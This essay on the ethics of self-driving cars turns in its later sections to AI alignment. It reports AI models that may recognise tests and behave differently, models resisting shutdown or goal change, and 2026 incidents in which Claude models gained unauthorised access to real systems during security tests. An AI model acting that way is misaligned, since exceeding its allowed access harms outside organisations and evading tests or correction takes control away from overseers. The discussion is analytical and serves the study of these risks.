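Journalists soon took up the subject. In May 2014 Lin wrote again in *Wired*, this time about cars programmed to choose what to hit. Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder* then opened with a car that drives its owner off a cliff to save two strangers. It called this "roughly speaking" Lin's problem, although it was much closer to Marcus's. Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) asked how a car should "optimize crashes", so Lin's vocabulary was spreading along with his examples. In December 2015 TED-Ed,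 which makes animated lessons for schools, released a video that Lin had written. In it, a heavy object falls from a lorry in front of a self-driving car, with an SUV on one side and a motorcycle on the other. Goodall's two motorcyclists appear soon afterwards. The video made Goodall's case easy for teachers to use, but its release doesn't show how many have taught with it.

Reporters also asked Lin to comment on other people's research. In the radio interview *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, Scott Simon asked him about a survey from MIT. Companies met with Lin too, and he lists Google, Tesla, Daimler, Nissan, Bosch and the insurer State Farm in an undated abstract for a talk, *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*. But according to *Programming how self-driving cars handle dilemmas is a challenge*, an excerpt on the Stanford centre's site, he told a reporter that BMW was the only carmaker he knew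 of with an internal group studying the issue. Daimler's public position was nearly the opposite of his advice. Ethics Alarms' *Self driving car ethics* (2017) quotes the company as denying that programmers or machines were "entitled to weigh the value of human lives" and promising to avoid dilemmas altogether.

In a Slashdot discussion of the May 2014 article, one reader rejected any car that might sacrifice its owner: "Me and mine are number one priority." Psychologists soon found this attitude to be common. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of between 182 and 451 Americans each. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

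Respondents did not want to buy such a car. Their median likelihood of buying, on a scale up to 100, was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. Most also opposed a rule requiring such sacrifices, and the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without the rule to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths by delaying the spread of a safer technology. The survey provided evidence that Lin's thought experiments could not, although what people say about a product they have never seen is weak evidence of what they will buy.

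The 2015 version of the paper cites Goodall and *Moral Machines*, by Wallach and Allen, but not Lin. If Lin influenced it, he probably did so through Goodall and the press.

The same three researchers and their colleagues then built the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

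Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by visitors' answers. The preference for the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in a "Southern" one, made up largely of Latin American countries. People in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

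The sample was very large but self-selected, and visitors who wanted the car to ignore age or status had no way to say so. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made this objection in *Nature* in 2020, and the Moral Machine team's list of papers includes a reply. The main text of the 2018 paper doesn't mention Lin, but it names hardly any earlier writers on cars, so the omission is little evidence either way about his influence.

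In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that Awad and colleagues called the only official guidance of this kind so far. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

Lin had reached much the same view on age. His chapter opens with a car that must hit either a girl of eight or a woman of 80. He argued that choosing by age would break the code of ethics of the main engineers' institute and would be hard to square with the German constitution. German experts could have heard this argument, since he gave a lecture in 2014 for a project of the Daimler and Benz Foundation. But German lawyers already knew what their constitution says about human dignity, and the 2006 ruling on hijacked airliners supported the same conclusion. This evidence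 doesn't show that Lin influenced Rule 9.

### Too rare, too certain, too distracting?

Critics have long said that the dilemmas are too unlikely to matter. Lin replied in *The Atlantic* that a programmer has to instruct the car for every foreseeable situation, including ones most drivers never face. In the chapter, he compared thought experiments to sending spiders into space to study how they spin webs. The experiment is still useful even though spiders don't live there, because the strange conditions isolate what the researchers want to test.

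That is a good defence of the method, but it does not show that engineers should spend much time on the results. A company with a limited budget may reasonably work on detecting pedestrians before working on how a car should choose between them.

Goodall came to think that the trolley problem was harming the study of self-driving car ethics. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, observed that it offers two options where a real driver has many, and treats outcomes as certain when nobody could predict them. A car's software might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will step out, and a 98 per cent chance that the next lane is clear. Critics could therefore dismiss the trolley problem and wrongly think they had disposed of the ethics of self-driving cars too.

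He proposed studying ordinary risk instead, and found his best examples in Google's patents. In one, a car is stuck behind a lorry that hides the traffic light, and its software must decide whether to move into the next lane for a better view. The software multiplies the severity of each possible accident by its probability. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which gives a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives 1. The figures are only illustrations, but somebody had to decide to rate hitting a pedestrian as five times as severe as being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

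Another patent describes a car travelling between a large lorry and a small car. The software moves it slightly away from the lorry and therefore closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, these adjustments will cause slightly more crashes for people in small cars, who were not consulted, even though no single adjustment decides who dies.

Goodall's examples support Lin's deeper claim, that the weights in such a program are "not intrinsic to or discoverable by science or engineering", better than Lin's own do. The claim is as true of lane position as of cliffs and school buses. It also survives the objection in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) that machine ethicists wrongly expect cars to imitate human moral reasoning, because the person who supplies the numbers has to reason morally even if the car only multiplies them.

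Lin did not think crashes were the only issue. He wrote that programming was "only one of many areas to reflect upon", and also discussed hacking, privacy, insurance, advertisers who might pay to route cars past their shops, and the loss of organ donors as roads became safer. *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*, another excerpt on the Stanford site, describes him as one of the few philosophers looking beyond the trolley problem. Even so, his most widely repeated examples were about whom to hit, and he continued to give such examples.

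The group later helped broaden the debate beyond the trolley problem. In 2022 Jenkins and two Czech philosophers, David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek, edited the anthology *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: The Trolley Problem and Beyond*. In its description of the book, Oxford University Press acknowledges that very few philosophers still think the trolley problem is a perfect analogy for driverless cars. The publisher lists chapters on mixed traffic, city design, privacy, and how society will share the benefits and burdens. Goodall had argued for such a change in 2016.

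### What driverless taxis have met on the road

Driverless taxis now provide evidence that neither Lin nor his critics had in 2013. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The study comes from the company itself, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an artefact. The result also supports the view that most of the moral gain from self-driving cars comes from reducing the number of crashes, rather than from choosing more fairly whom to hit.

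In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, when children might have been crossing. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six, and the child had only minor injuries. Neither case involved a choice between victims like the one in Marcus's school bus example. Investigators of the Santa Monica crash had to consider whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which is a question about how much risk to impose on children for the sake of a quicker journey.

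That is a moral question of the kind Goodall had in mind, and a programmer settles it in advance, as Lin said. Outsiders can hardly check the answer, because Waymo publishes its crash figures but not the weights its software gives to a passenger's time and a pedestrian's safety. Lin's request that companies show their reasoning therefore applies to the speed of a taxi outside a school at least as well as it did to the cliff.

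## How the group's approach relates to AI safety and alignment

Many of the problems that alignment researchers work on already appear in the 2008 Navy report, but the report concerns a different kind of machine. Lin and colleagues expected robots built for one job, such as patrolling a border, and thought a general-purpose robot was "much more distant". They wrote that engineers building a narrow machine could begin with the basic rules for its task, which the military had already codified. Alignment research is mostly about general systems, which learn their aims in training and which people then use for tasks nobody listed beforehand.

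Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out a similar gap in machine ethics as a whole in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*. The field usually studied agents that had more autonomy than existing machines but less than people, and that a human society would design step by step. These assumptions fit the near future well and make the problem much simpler, but they may not hold for a machine as capable as a person.

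### Whose morality, and whose orders

Engineers work from specifications, but Lin and colleagues saw that there was no specification for moral behaviour in general and no single answer to the question of "whose morality" a machine should have. They settled the question quickly for military robots, because the US military has a code of ethics and nobody was proposing to program in another nation's.

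OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has no such code to borrow. Its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks those who may give instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Like the Navy report, this ranking establishes who decides but not what is right. Unlike a military code, which is backed by a government and treaties, the Spec is backed only by a company. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape", but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level.

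In their Navy report, Lin and colleagues argued that fixed responses would fail once robots met conditions nobody had anticipated. OpenAI gave much the same reason for revising the Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The two approaches differ in how the rules get into the machine. Lin and colleagues imagined a robot that stored its rules in an explicit form an engineer could read. The Spec describes conduct that OpenAI hopes training will produce, so reading it doesn't show what a model has learned.

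Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in rival company Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The Navy report recommended both, with the laws of war for now and a good warrior's character later. These ideas are strikingly similar, but a reader of Aristotle could have reached them independently.

Refusal of orders is a harder problem. In the report's example, a commander orders a robot to attack a house that harbours insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls, and it refuses because its rules require it to minimise civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether the officer should defer to the robot, which may have better information, and who would be responsible for whatever followed. They also left open whether letting robots refuse might widen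 the grounds on which human soldiers could.

OpenAI's position is closer to the officer's. Its models have firm safety boundaries, but within them, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as if the user had already decided. This ranking still does not determine who is to blame when the user turns out to be wrong.

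The robot outside the house is also an easier case than a trained model. It refuses because of a rule that its own side wrote, so its superiors can find the rule and change it. A trained model may refuse because of an aim that nobody wrote down, and the same independence that leads it to spare the children could also lead it to block a legitimate correction.

### Switching it off

The report found two faults in a kill switch that lets an operator shut down a misbehaving robot from a distance. The operator acts only after something has gone wrong, and in war somebody may already be dead by then. The enemy could also exploit the switch.

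Alignment researchers worry that the machine itself may resist being turned off or having its goal changed. With almost any goal, it would achieve less of that goal if either happened, so a machine that can plan has a reason to prevent both, even if it doesn't fear death.

One of the report's suggestions looks risky in this light because engineers would be building self-defence into a robot, a behaviour that alignment researchers fear will emerge without anyone designing it. Lin and colleagues asked whether a military robot, which could cost anything from $100,000 to millions of dollars, should be able to defend itself, even against an American civilian who threatened to destroy it. They thought that self-defence might also help it to escape capture and hacking. They recognised a drawback, since a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can hold its fire. But a robot that resists capture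 also has to recognise who is authorised to control it, and if it makes a mistake it will fight its own side.

OpenAI's revised Spec requires models to support correction and shutdown but doesn't explain how to build models that do. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2016 that designers could make even a superintelligent learner stop when someone presses a "big red button" and keep it from learning to disable the button in advance.

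### What a test can show

Lin and colleagues put most of their trust in testing. A robot would pass increasingly hard trials away from people and meet civilians only at the end. If it then matched the typical soldier, they considered deploying it "clearly acceptable". Seven pages later they were less confident, because battlefields differ from test grounds, a robot may run on millions of lines of code, and users keep finding new errors in ordinary software after its release.

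The comparison with a soldier also becomes less useful as machines improve. According to an article posted by Stanford CIS, AI more capable than people might have different moral duties, and so might have to act differently.

Alignment researchers have inherited the doubts about testing and added a more serious one, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. More tests of the same kind would not help, because a model that could distinguish them from real use could pass them all.

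METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, a reason that will stop applying as models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing.

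Tests are also no longer isolated from the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that it had missed a batch containing a fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

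The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both sets of tests show that the Navy report's "human-free environments" are hard to build for software. The figures don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because the models ran without the security safeguards of the released versions. In its new Spec, OpenAI tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation.

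### "Quite some time"

Lin and colleagues discussed "robots running amok" in two paragraphs of the Navy report. They expected it to be "quite some time" before robots might "radically evolve their intelligence" and escape their programmed morality. They thought a much nearer danger was that an enemy could hack a robot and take it over. They did not foresee that AI systems would do the hacking.

"Quite some time" is too vague to be proved wrong, and eighteen years may well qualify. No model rewrote its own values in the 2026 incidents, so they fall short of the scenario. But AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which is the nearest thing to machines evolving their own intelligence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was "very low". In November, after seeing extensive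 private data, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

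Lin and colleagues also rejected a research moratorium, arguing that many of the dangers were not imminent enough to justify one and that ethicists could study them while engineers kept working. They added that a country that banned autonomous military robots on its own would only handicap itself. The argument about unilateral bans is as strong as it was, but the argument from imminence is weaker now, because studying the risks in parallel works only if the research keeps up with development, and METR's reviews suggest that it is falling behind. METR's judgement that present risk is low still counts against an emergency halt, but opponents of a moratorium now need a better reason than the danger being far away.

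### Petersen's answer to Bostrom

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, brought the alignment debate into the group's second anthology. His chapter, *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016, preprint), responds to *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine as intelligent as a person designs a better one, and so on, until the result far surpasses human minds. Its goal could be almost anything. If a paperclip company built it to make as many paperclips as possible, it might turn everything, including people, into paperclips.

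Bostrom's machine has the "slave morality" that the Navy report relied on, since it chooses how to reach its goal but does not choose the goal itself. Lin and colleagues thought that a robot would be much more dangerous if it could set its own goals, but Bostrom's machine is dangerous without being able to do this.

Petersen replies that nobody could fully program even the paperclip goal. Some details would remain open, such as whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. The machine would have to work out such details itself, so it would have to learn its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. That seems impossible, because learning needs a standard of success, and any standard by which the machine corrected its final goal would appear to be its real final goal.

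Petersen's solution is coherence. People make a vague aim, such as happiness, more exact by fitting it together with their other aims and with what they know about the world. Coherence can guide this reasoning, but it is too formal to be a goal itself.

A coherent agent must also plan consistently over time. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, although she knows she will be horrified and cancel when the day comes. She might have to hire thugs to drag her there, so she seems more like two people in conflict than one person with odd tastes.

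Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendant, and what matters is that the goal continues. Petersen then argues that a machine that expects its successors to carry on its goals should recognize that it is carrying on its makers' goals, and it can work out that they wanted paperclips to hold paper. The makers' goals are in turn connected to other people's, so the machine would look for a coherent way to serve everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

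The backward step is the weakest. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because otherwise those goals are less likely to be achieved. That gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals where they differ from its own. People often understand what their parents wanted for them and do something else, and that is not incoherent.

Petersen's argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making paperclips of one alloy, shape and size. He admitted that with such a goal "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his conclusion needs every step of the argument to hold. For example, if there were six steps, each 82 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all six held would be about 30 per cent.

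Evidence from current models supports his starting point better than his conclusion. Companies do train models to learn what people value, because nobody can write it all out. But METR's reviewers could not rule out that the models had learned something else.

### Is machine ethics the wrong approach?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* that it was misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to grant them rights. He proposed a science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves.

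He had a point, because an ethical theory specifies what a machine ought to do but doesn't guarantee that the machine will do it. A proof would also be much stronger than the Navy report's tests, which can only sample a robot's behaviour.

But Lin and colleagues had already given a good reply in the Navy report. They wrote that when a robot with even limited autonomy must choose between courses of action, the concern for safety turns into a need for moral judgment. Engineers can prove that a program meets a specification, but somebody first has to say which harms the specification should exclude. The robot outside the house endangers the children if it fires and may endanger its own side's soldiers if it doesn't, and no proof can decide which choice counts as safe.

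Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, moved some way towards this view. They still thought it misguided to treat all intelligent machines as moral agents, and rejected attempts to limit harm merely by constraining what a machine does. But they wanted safety engineering to aim at what humans value, which again raises the question of whose values. No one has produced the proof, either. Anthropic argues in terms of probability, and its *Risk Report* calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely".

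Yampolskiy and Fox criticised machine ethics as a field, and the Navy report had taken much of its machine ethics from Wallach and Allen. A shared literature therefore explains the common questions at least as well as any influence from the group. Petersen's chapter in the group's book borrows from alignment research. He cites Bostrom, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and several technical papers on AI goals, but the only publication of the group's that he cites is his own chapter in the 2012 anthology.

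### Near-term and long-term

The group has mostly chosen near-term questions, about technology in use or expected soon. Petersen took the long-term danger seriously, but he also pointed out that philanthropists were giving money to AI safety that would otherwise have saved people from starvation, and that too much caution could delay a friendly superintelligence that might end famine or cancer. Near-term claims are also easier to check. Researchers can compare a claim about driverless cars with crash records, but in 2014 nobody could test Bostrom's claims about superintelligence in that way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) still disputed one of them, arguing in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that ethical behaviour is not especially difficult to implement.

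One argument for long-term work is the size of the possible loss. Petersen observed that a single event could wipe out humanity, and that our survival so far is no evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Shulman and colleagues make an argument that is more awkward for the group. If methods designed for limited machines depend on assumptions that fail for more capable ones, solving the near-term problems first may be poor preparation.

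The Navy report's reasoning also supports the long-term side. Lin and colleagues defended studying weapons that "may be years away" because it was better to sort out the issues early. Yet they declined to dwell on rights for machines with free will because they considered the subject too speculative. They treated the two cases differently only because of a forecast about the technology.

In 2008, Lin, Abney and Bekey briefly considered some people's fear that letting machines make ethical decisions would cross a threshold and lead inevitably to disaster. Without more detail, they wrote, this looked like a slippery-slope fallacy. They were more worried about pressure to turn obedient robots into fully autonomous ones. They thought the only sure way to stop robots from demanding equal treatment was never to build one that could choose its own goals, but they doubted that a ban on such robots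 could be enforced internationally. They took some comfort from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did not expect the issue to arise until at least the 2020s.

By 2017 Lin, Abney and Jenkins were willing to publish Petersen's chapter, and White and Baum's on liability for robots that could cause a global catastrophe. They may not have agreed with either chapter, but they evidently thought the subject belonged in robot ethics. Incidents like those of 2026 make it hard to separate work on present-day harms from work on the risks of more capable models. When a model breaks into a real organisation's systems, the break-in causes harm now and is also some evidence of how a more capable model might treat the limits of its task.
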